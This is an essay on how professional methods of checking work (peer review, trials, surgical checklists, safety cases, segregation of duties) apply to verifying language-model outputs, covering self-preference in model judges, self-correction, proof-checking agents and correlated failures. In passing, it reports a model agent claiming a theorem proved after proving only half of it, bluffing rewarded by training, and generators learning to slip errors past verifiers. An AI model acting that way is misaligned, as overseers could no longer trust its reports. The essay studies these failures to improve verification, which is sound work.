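# What Science, Law, Medicine and Engineering Teach About Verifying AI Outputs

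## How four professions check work, and what checking an AI involves

Most people rely on expert work that they cannot check. A patient under anaesthetic cannot count the surgeon's sponges, a juror did not see the crime, and few passengers could read an autopilot's code. Science, law, medicine and engineering each developed a method of catching errors on behalf of such people: peer review, the adversarial trial, the clinical checklist and the engineering safety case. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce proofs, legal briefs, patient summaries and software, and the people who receive these often cannot check them either. Whether the professions' methods still catch errors when a model produces or checks the work depends on why they worked among people.

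### Fluent work in large amounts

A language model produces text by predicting, a word or part of a word at a time, what is likely to follow the preceding text. Developers train it on a vast body of human writing and then on feedback about its answers. The result reads well whether or not it is true. The essay *Automation and Validation* calls such output "plausible by construction", which makes it hard to check. A model's wrong answer can look much like its right one, without the signs of carelessness that a careless person often leaves.

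Polished prose used to be a rough sign of care in a scientific paper. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and identified those whose abstracts resembled text rewritten by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers with no sign of a model's help, but with a worse chance among the model-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The data are correlational, so they cannot show that a model made anyone's science worse, and they stop in June 2024, so they do not cover the far stronger models of 2026. They do suggest that an editor who still sorted manuscripts by polish would rank some weaker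 papers above stronger ones.

Researchers who took up language models also posted 36% more papers than comparable colleagues who had not on arXiv, the largest preprint server, and nearly 60% more on SSRN, which serves the social sciences and law. This adds to reviewers' workload. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that one AI conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. arXiv has decided to cap individual submissions (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected a paper without review because it had more submissions than its reviewers could handle.

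*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) calls this backlog verification debt, meaning the checking that remains outstanding on a claim after somebody has started to build on it. Its examples include OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. An untested idea in a notebook is harmless until an experiment or a second claim rests on it. Each further step then makes a mistake more damaging and its origin harder to trace. Teams can accumulate this debt quickly. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams working separately all found that AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it, which the study calls a consumption bottleneck. The sample is small, and the study offers the bottleneck only as a candidate mechanism.

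### Generators, evaluators and two kinds of mistake

Every method of checking has a generator, the person or model that produces the work, and an evaluator, the person, model or program that decides whether the work is acceptable. A model judge is a language model acting as the evaluator. An evaluator can err by passing work that is wrong (a false acceptance) or turning away work that is right (a false rejection).

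False acceptances and false rejections trade off against each other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and an evaluator accepts a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects a twentieth of the right ones. It accepts 20 wrong answers and 855 right ones, and rejects 45 right ones. A user who sees only accepted answers gets a wrong one about 2.3% of the time instead of 10%. A stricter evaluator would accept fewer wrong answers but probably reject more right ones. An evaluator that rejected everything would never accept a wrong answer, but it would be useless.

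Much AI work now involves a series of steps rather than a single answer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. For example, one call to a model drafts an outline, a second checks it against some criteria, and a third writes the document. An agent is a model that directs its own process. Given a bug report, it opens files, edits them, runs the tests and chooses its next action based on the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in its definition that an agent does this with little or no human oversight.

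Errors compound over long chains of steps. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right and no errors are corrected, a twenty-step task will be free of errors only about 36% of the time. This is a reason to put evaluators between the steps as well as at the end. Anthropic describes two ways to do this. One is a gate, which is ordinary code that tests an intermediate result, and the other is a loop in which one model call generates output and another criticises it. Anthropic also recommends that agents get "ground truth" at each step, such as the results of running code.

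### The four institutions

In peer review, researchers submit a manuscript, and an editor decides whether to publish it after taking advice from independent experts in the field. The researchers have to persuade these experts, called referees, that the methods and data support the claims. Referees may object to anything in the paper before publication, and any reader may publish a criticism afterward. Referees usually read the work without redoing it. They are almost always unpaid, and Verma notes that much of the reviewing falls to graduate students and other early-career researchers.

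In an adversarial trial, the form used in common-law countries such as England and the United States, each side generates its own account of the same events, and a judge or jury that has done no investigation chooses between them. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant ordinarily does not have to prove anything. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. The right to object belongs mainly to the opposing side, which can cross-examine witnesses and challenge evidence, and has a strong motive to do it well.

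The best-known clinical checklist, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist of 2008, requires the operating team to stop three times: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks its own work, usually with a nurse reading out the items. It must confirm a few narrow facts, such as that this is the right patient and that the instrument count is complete. Anyone in the room may object, however junior, and the pauses are partly meant to encourage this.

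Engineers who build an aircraft or a nuclear plant have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose safety cases, describe the work in eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). The developers describe the environment, state what the system is to do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and confirm that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements, with more independence between builders and verifiers when the stakes are higher. The last step is the safety case itself, which has to show that the earlier steps suffice. The developer carries the burden of proof, a regulator typically decides whether the system may operate, and other people can challenge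 specific claims in the written argument.

### Verification and validation

Two of those eight steps, verification and validation, sound alike but fail very differently. Verification means checking whether the work meets its specification, the statement of what it should do, while validation means checking whether that specification was the right one.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. Investigators have traced the failures to validation instead. Their example is MCAS, the flight-control function behind the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its requirements did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor. *Automation and Validation* gives a smaller case, collision-avoidance software with a formal proof of correctness.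 The proof applied to two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, conditions in which the software is hardly needed.

The distinction also applies to AI output. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that verifies a formally written mathematical proof, accepting it only if every step follows. But as Celik and Al-Hashimi point out, a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the problem that mathematicians meant. Likewise, a coding agent's patch can pass every test and still not suit the larger system, which is why Anthropic keeps human review in the process.

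Aviation's good record on verification gives limited reassurance about AI, because it depends on engineers knowing how an implementation behaves in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can know this about a system that learned its behaviour from data. Validation is also hard, because the developer of a general-purpose model has no definite environment in which to look for hazards. But both difficulties concern the model as a whole, and a single output is often easier to check. For example, a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, so one can check it without understanding the model.

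### When checking is cheap, and when it is not

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trial division means testing two dozen primes, up to 89, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. Producing a solution often requires searching through many candidates, while checking requires testing only one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that internet security depends on this gap, which can also make an unreliable AI usable because its wrong answers are easy to discard. People can widen the gap by preparing in advance. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of writing test cases for code. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but a good set of tests, once written, checks each new attempt in seconds.

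The advantage shrinks or reverses for other kinds of work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it helps people would take years. Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check. A reviewer who finds a security hole can show it to a colleague in minutes, but somebody has to search the whole program to confirm that it has none.

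Even in mathematics, where checking is supposed to be easy, a proof can take longer to check than to produce. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. Hales (2024) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years until they quit, exhausted. The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification from the referees. Hales had meanwhile started a project to rewrite the proof so that a proof-checking program could confirm it, which took until 2014 and about 20 work-years. He had begun experimenting with the geometry around 1989, so the proof took roughly nine years to produce and another sixteen to check.

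*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project corrected hundreds of small errors, and that a computer can now recheck the main statement in about five hours, though one of the supporting calculations needs about 5,000 hours of processor time. The paper also concedes that the project verified the rewritten proof, not the original.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where errors do serious harm, objects to handing laborious checking to another model. Somebody must then check that model, it argues, and as long as a person is accountable, the chain ends with a human reviewer whose hours are limited. It adds that better models may make the problem worse, because their errors are rarer and human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors. The first objection seems too strong as a general rule. When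 the chain ends in a proof checker, a person has to read the statement being proved but doesn't have to redo the logic each time. The objection is much stronger for legal briefs and diagnoses, because no such program exists for them.

### Four conditions of transfer

Cost aside, a method of checking can fail because it depends on a condition that holds for people but not for models. Four such conditions matter most.

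1. The evaluator's errors must differ from the generator's. If a generator gets ten answers in a hundred wrong, and the evaluator independently misses one wrong answer in ten, about one bad answer gets through. If the evaluator shares the misconception behind all ten, all ten get through. A proof checker does well here, because a false proof would have to contain exactly the mistake that triggers an unknown bug in the program. Two copies of the same language model offer no such protection.

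2. The evaluator must gain nothing by passing bad work. A referee earns nothing when the paper appears, and a judge with money riding on the verdict has to step aside. A company that tests its own product before a launch is in a weaker position. With a model, the nearest thing to a gain is whatever its training rewarded. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The same process has a drawback: where the check is loose, training also rewards answers that pass without being right. A model judge that learned from such rewards may lean towards acceptance with no intention behind it.

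3. The evidence must be open to inspection. Hales and colleagues invited readers to run the main verification on their own computers, so nobody has to take their word for it. A model's summary of sources that it does not show gives the reader nothing comparable. Nor does a list of references settle the matter. Celik and Al-Hashimi insist that a paper attached to a claim does not support it until somebody has read the paper and found the evidence there. They would have research teams record where each claim came from, what it depends on, and who has checked it.

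4. A negative finding must have consequences. An aircraft without approval stays on the ground, and a prosecution that falls short of its standard of proof ends in acquittal. For research with AI, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose decision gates, points at which work stops until someone has examined the claims that the next stage needs, or until an accountable person has explicitly accepted the risk of going on without that. In an automated workflow the equivalent can be a few lines of code that keep the next step from running when a test fails. A warning that lands in a log while the agent carries on changes nothing.

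## Separating the person or model that produces work from the one that checks it

People check their own work badly for at least two reasons. Someone who misread the instructions will probably misread them again, and someone who has just argued for a conclusion already believes it and has little motive to look for flaws. The effect of belief is hard to isolate because other people's arguments may also be better or worse than one's own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people judge their own arguments presented as someone else's.

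Researchers gave 237 people five short logic problems. For each problem, participants picked one of five answers and wrote down a reason. The researchers then showed the problems again, each with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and let people change their minds. For one problem, they misreported the participant's earlier answer and presented the real answer and argument as someone else's. Of the people who missed the swap, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it defended a wrong answer (66%) than a right one (41%).

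In a further experiment, 174 people gave quick intuitive answers before writing any arguments. On one problem, only 23 of 164 people switched answers after writing their argument, and they dropped wrong answers about as often as right ones. The researchers later showed people their own argument on that problem as if it were a stranger's. Of those who didn't notice, 58% rejected it, and they again rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones.

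About half the participants noticed the swap, and the analysis leaves them out. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a commentary on the paper, notes that these people tended to be better at the logic problems, so the rest may not have been paying attention. Inattention alone would not make people more critical of their wrong arguments than of their right ones, though it could inflate the totals. A more important limit is that the trick changed two things at once, because people thought both that the argument was a stranger's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues accept that disagreement matters, since people are also lenient toward strangers' arguments for conclusions they share. If so, a second person who has already heard the answer and agreed with it may be nearly as lenient as its author.

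### Independence in finance, engineering and medicine

Accountants' basic safeguard against fraud and error is called segregation of duties. In a well-run firm, the employee who adds a supplier to the books cannot approve that supplier's invoices, and other people send the money and compare the bank statement with the ledger. A clerk who held all these powers could invent a supplier and pay it. When the powers are divided, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and a colleague has a chance to catch an honest mistake, such as an extra zero. Banks apply the same rule, which they call maker-checker, to single transactions. One employee enters a transfer and another releases it, which does little good unless the second employee checks the transfer first.

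Engineers ask for more than a second person to check the work. IEEE 1012 is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* lists the three kinds of independence that the institute requires of an outside team. Technical independence means the team forms its own understanding of the system instead of relying on the developers' analysis. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine and reports what it finds without needing the developers' permission. Financial independence means the developers do not control the team's budget, so they cannot cut its funding after an unwelcome finding.

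The last two exist because of ordinary pressure on projects. A National Academies Press volume on the subject warns that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checking, even when large software changes call for more of it. *SWE-141*, a requirement in NASA's software rules, makes the checking compulsory for the agency's top category of projects, for projects in the next category with class A or B payloads (the classes for which NASA tolerates the least risk), and for any others that senior officials select. Project managers cannot waive the requirement on their own. Requests to relax it go to NASA's safety and mission assurance leadership, to keep the decision away from the project's own pressures.

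Medicine has better measurements of what happens when an organisation requires independent checks but does not get them. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* describes an independent check as one in which the second nurse reads the original order, compares it with the prepared dose, and only then looks at the first nurse's verification. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

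Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses completed some form of double check for over 93% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a required double check than without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

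The study included too few independent checks (36) to show whether independent checking works, but it does show that a rule requiring two nurses seldom produces two opinions. Where the rules let nurses choose, they double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. This may be because nurses who ask for a check want a second opinion. But they also chose which doses to check, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

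Other evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found thirteen studies of very uneven quality, three of them randomised. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand medicines, though the original researchers doubted that this was clinically important. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double check could have stopped 29 errors that nurses had already made, but it stopped none of them. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses reviewed the incorrect step together and did not notice the error. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, attributes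 much of the problem to the hospital expecting careful second checks from nurses who had no time to do them.

### When a model checks its own answer

A language model may fail to correct a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because something about the situation keeps it from using what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer began the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Everything else was identical, so a model that corrected the user but not itself must have had the knowledge.

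Tsui calculates a model's blind spot by dividing its accuracy when the error is its own by its accuracy when the error is the user's, then subtracting the result from one. A model that recovers the right answer from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 openly available models and about 2,000 problems, which ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. A small Llama model reached 97% on school word problems.

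Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer and letting the model continue shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about level with DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Ordinary training conversations almost never contain words such as "wait" or "hold on", while those used to train reasoning models are full of them. Training a Llama model further on 5,306 examples, chosen from data rich in such corrections, cut its blind spot by 76%.

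The 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for the leading models of 2026, since most of them are reasoning models, which had little or no blind spot. Every test item also contained an error, so the gain from "Wait" doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a right answer. These errors were planted, and when Tsui instead took mistakes that models had made by themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to catch the rest wherever those mistakes appeared, which is a reason to doubt that moving a mistake to a new place is enough.

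Models also tend to rate their own answers too highly, although researchers disagree about how much of this is bias. Because a strong model's answers may deserve high marks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the marks a model judge gives its own responses with reference judgments of their quality, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that got a hard question wrong will often accept a wrong answer to it from any source. A fair test therefore has to measure whether the judge favors its own wrong answer more than it favors an equally wrong one from an equally able model.

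Two studies from the second half of 2026 seem to conflict on whether models favor their own work when it is unlabelled. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of passages of writing, so that style could not reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on written answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even without names attached. A version of the model Qwen almost never ranked its own answers first, but still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

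The most likely reconciliation is that labels cause some of the bias and the text itself causes the rest. A model that rates a certain treatment as best will recommend it, and will also approve an answer that recommends it, even if the name is removed from the answer.

### Five degrees of separation

Developers can put more or less distance between a generator and its evaluator. In order of increasing distance:

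1. **Same conversation.** The model reviews its answer with the whole exchange still in its context, the text it has in front of it. This costs least and protects least, as Tsui's planted errors show, though a reasoning model or a prompt to reconsider recovers much of the loss.

2. **Fresh context.** A new call to the same model receives the task and the answer, but not the path between them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who built a mathematics agent at Google DeepMind, report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that a model can recognise flaws it had overlooked once its final answer stands apart from its working. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. A fresh context removes the chain. It leaves the model's knowledge and misconceptions exactly as they were.

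3. **Different model.** Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, advises that where only a model can judge, it should be a different model from the one that did the work. This avoids literal self-preference, and a stronger evaluator may also know things that the generator does not. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by about as much as they favoured their own. A sibling model may therefore remove less bias than its different name suggests.

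4. **Different company.** Going outside the family should help with that bias, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behave like them, whoever made them. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, which also limits what a panel of several judges can add.

5. **Different kind of checker.** A test suite or a proof checker has no reason to share the generator's misconceptions, but it checks only what somebody managed to state precisely.

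Software developers already seem to prefer checks that don't rely on a model's judgment, where they can get them. Macedo classified fifty published "loops", which are reusable instructions that let a coding agent work, check the result and try again. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as comparing the output with a stored correct one, another fifth on fixed rules, and only 22% on a model judge. The collection shows how contributors designed their loops, but not whether the loops worked.

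### KAPPA, role by role

She and Wang (2026), two statisticians at Purdue University, combine several of these degrees of separation in *KAPPA*, open-source software that checks the proofs in statistics papers. Its Claude agents, each with its own context, translate a paper's results and proofs into the language of the proof checker Lean. The cheaper of two Claude models does most of the writing, and the stronger one reviews it.

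A demonstration note that comes with the software contains a false lemma, that x² is at least x for every real number x. The proof relies on the false claim that x and x − 1 always have the same sign.

- The architect listed the note's results and what each depends on, and the drafter wrote the lemma as a Lean statement, with a separate obligation for each step of the proof.
- The gate compared that statement with the printed one before anybody tried to prove it, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is worthless. When the gate approves a statement, it records a fingerprint, a code that would change if someone later altered the statement.
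- The prover followed the printed proof and could not justify the claim about signs. The rules do not let it go looking for a better argument, since the question is whether the paper's own argument works, so it stopped there.
- The issue checker took x = ½, for which x² is only ¼, and had Lean confirm that this refutes the lemma.
- The auditor confirmed that the refuted claim was the printed one, no stronger, and only then did the error go on record. When a proof succeeds, the auditor instead recompiles it, compares the fingerprints and runs a script that lists every assumption the proof uses.
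- The compiler gathered material for a report, and a fact-check agent compared the draft with the records. It found nine problems, including a suggested repair that no reviewer had proposed.

A coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the report, but the software's permissions prevent it from writing proofs or reviews, and prevent reviewers from changing the work they review. The software enforces this segregation of duties, whereas a bank has to rely partly on its staff to maintain it.

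She and Wang tested KAPPA on the uncorrected versions of three published papers that their authors later corrected. KAPPA found the published error in all three, and further problems that She and Wang confirmed by hand. They also gave the papers directly to the stronger Claude model with access to Lean. This agent found the published errors too, but it classified only 20 of the 23 results correctly, while KAPPA classified all 23 correctly. Six of the agent's verdicts rested on an unstated assumption, on a narrower claim than the paper's, or on no Lean evidence. In one case, it reported a theorem as proved after proving only half of it.

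It is unclear how much of this gain comes from separating the roles, because KAPPA also adds fingerprints, scripts and a fixed procedure. The fact-checker provides better evidence for separation. It found between 9 and 25 problems in the first draft of every report, although the reviewer was also a stronger model. The tests cover 42 results in seven papers, which She and Wang consider too few to estimate error rates. A full first check cost between $10 and $65.

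Reviewers can also reject good work. In one run of an earlier version, the gate rated a statement faithful to the paper but failed it twice because the permission system had blocked a command the gate needed for its evidence. Work on a result that depended on that statement never started.

### Aletheia and DeepSeekMath-V2

Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that Feng and colleagues describe, works in ordinary mathematical prose and has three roles. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser repairs it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. All three roles use a Gemini base model, so mainly context separates them. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, the agent returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues value the fact that the agent can give up, because this saves work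 for the mathematicians who read its output.

The verifier did much worse on problems with no known solution. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that experts could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 solved an easier reading of it, a validation failure that rereading the proof would not reveal.

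A verifier can reject most of the wrong answers it sees and still pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose that 70 of the 700 answers had been right, and that the verifier had passed 63 of these and 137 of the 630 wrong ones. It would have stopped 78% of the wrong answers, yet more than two thirds of the answers it passed would have been wrong. On harder problems, where fewer answers are right, a verifier has to reject a larger share of the wrong ones to keep the answers it passes reliable. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a verifier passes one wrong answer in five and its mistakes are independent, a generator that submits five different wrong answers has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting at least one through. Models have improved a great deal since that run, but the same arithmetic applies to any loop that ends at the first approval.

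Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 successful problems to Deep Think, an earlier agent, running on the same base model. It solved 8, using about twice the computation. This is weaker evidence for a separate verifier than it may seem, because the 13 problems were selected because Aletheia had solved them, and almost any other system would look worse on them. The broader comparison on Olympiad-style problems is fairer. Aletheia scored 95.1% and beat Deep Think at every amount of computation tested.

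*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to check its own proofs. Its developers first trained a verifier to find faults in written proofs. Such a verifier may also invent faults and reject correct proofs, so they added meta-verification, a further check on whether the reported faults are real. They then rewarded the proof generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proof before submitting it. As the generator improved, they used more computation for verification to label harder proofs automatically, and trained a better verifier on those labels.

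This treats self-checking as a skill that training can improve, which fits Tsui's finding about training data. It also makes the generator and evaluator less separate. A generator trained on a verifier's approval can learn to make errors that the verifier misses, and the verifier must then be improved to detect them. Meta-verification guards more directly against reports of faults that don't exist than against missed faults. In KAPPA, by contrast, no model's approval can make an invalid proof pass Lean, though models still decide whether the Lean statement matches the paper.

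### Which conditions hold for models

Of the four conditions for transfer, the hardest to meet is that the checker makes different errors from the producer. Giving the same model a fresh context meets this condition only weakly, because it changes the model's input but not what the model has learned. Using a different kind of checker meets the condition best.

A model judge only partly meets the condition that the evaluator gains nothing by passing bad work. It has no financial stake in a launch, but self-preference can still bias it toward approval. The people who run it may also have the motives that managerial and financial independence, in IEEE's terms, are meant to control. If one team pays for both models, writes both sets of instructions and can rerun the evaluator until it approves, the evaluator has at most technical independence.

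Inspection and consequences carry over to AI more easily, if someone builds them in. Anyone can recompile KAPPA's proofs without a language model, whereas a hospital has no comparable way to confirm that the second nurse checked. A statement that fails KAPPA's gate goes back to the drafter.

### What to hide from the evaluator

An evaluator should not see who produced the work. The label experiment by Chae and colleagues provides the clearest reason, and journals conceal authors' names from referees for a similar reason. This precaution is easy to take, but it does not replace using a different evaluator, because self-preference can persist without labels.

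Where the task allows, the evaluator should also reach its own verdict before seeing the generator's answer or anyone else's verdict. Calculating a dose from the original order and then comparing it with a colleague's number is a different task from reading that number and agreeing with it. A model judge can likewise solve a problem before reading the proposed answer. This is impractical for a long proof, because the evaluator has to read the proof to check it, but it can still work without seeing the generator's assurances that the proof is right.

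Testing an evaluator requires hiding information more strictly. To test KAPPA, She and Wang kept the answer keys and published corrections from its agents, cut off network access, and found no leaks in the 443 transcripts they searched. They could not remove what the models might have learned in training, and two of the three corrections were published before the models' training data ended.

The evaluator needs to see the task, the original sources and the evidence. KAPPA's gate could not work without the printed paper, and a nurse who sees only the syringe cannot tell whether the dose is right. It is less clear whether the evaluator should see the generator's working. Feng and colleagues had good results from keeping it from the verifier, but it may also reveal a guess or a shortcut that the finished answer conceals. The nurses' procedure suggests a compromise in which the evaluator records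 a verdict on the answer alone, then reads the working and may reject an answer it had accepted.

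## When checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checker misses a fifth of the wrong ones. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the model's errors, 20 wrong answers get through, or 2% of all answers. Now suppose the checker shares the misconception behind half of the model's errors. It passes all 50 of those and a fifth of the other 50, so 60 wrong answers get through, or 6%. A second checker with the same misconception would hardly help, because even if it caught eight of the other ten errors, 52 would remain.

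When two checkers, or a generator and its checker, make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance, statisticians call the errors correlated. Software engineers measured correlated errors long before language models existed, because they hoped to build one very reliable system from several ordinary programs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, engineers have several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together only once in a million runs.

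Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to take radar readings, evaluate 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

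Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

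The common faults that Knight and Leveson first identified all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

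Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically how programmers who work separately can write programs that fail on the same inputs. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their central idea is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

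Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01% of them. If instead all the failures fall on a tenth of the inputs, where programs fail 10% of the time, two programs fail together on 0.1% of all inputs, ten times as often, even if the programmers work separately.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that the student programmers had followed no common development standard, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the program was too small. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

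Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because a voting system compares outputs and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also pointed out that the team's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

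Knight and Leveson seem clearly right about independence, but they never claimed that voting was useless, and in their own data it helped a great deal. A single program failed about 700 times per million cases on average. A majority vote of three failed about 40 times, roughly a seventeenth as often, but would have failed only about once if the programs' failures had been independent.

Later researchers mostly argued over how to weigh those two facts. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions are significantly better than one good one, especially where failure is expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using several versions helps, but no agreement on how much. They argued that engineers can't assume independence and so have to assess how dependent the versions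 of a particular system are, which is hard.

For the most critical systems, it may be impossible to show that failures are independent. Regulators want catastrophic failures in an airliner's flight controls to occur less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

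### The same experiment with AI programmers

Language models make extra versions of a program very easy to produce, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases.

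The other 21 programs often failed together. On 429 cases, two or more of them failed, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. In 121 of the 210 pairs among the 21, both programs failed on exactly the same cases, and many of these pairs combined programs written by different companies' agents or in different languages. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

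Voting helped here too, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for majorities of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for voting, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and almost any two others would outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

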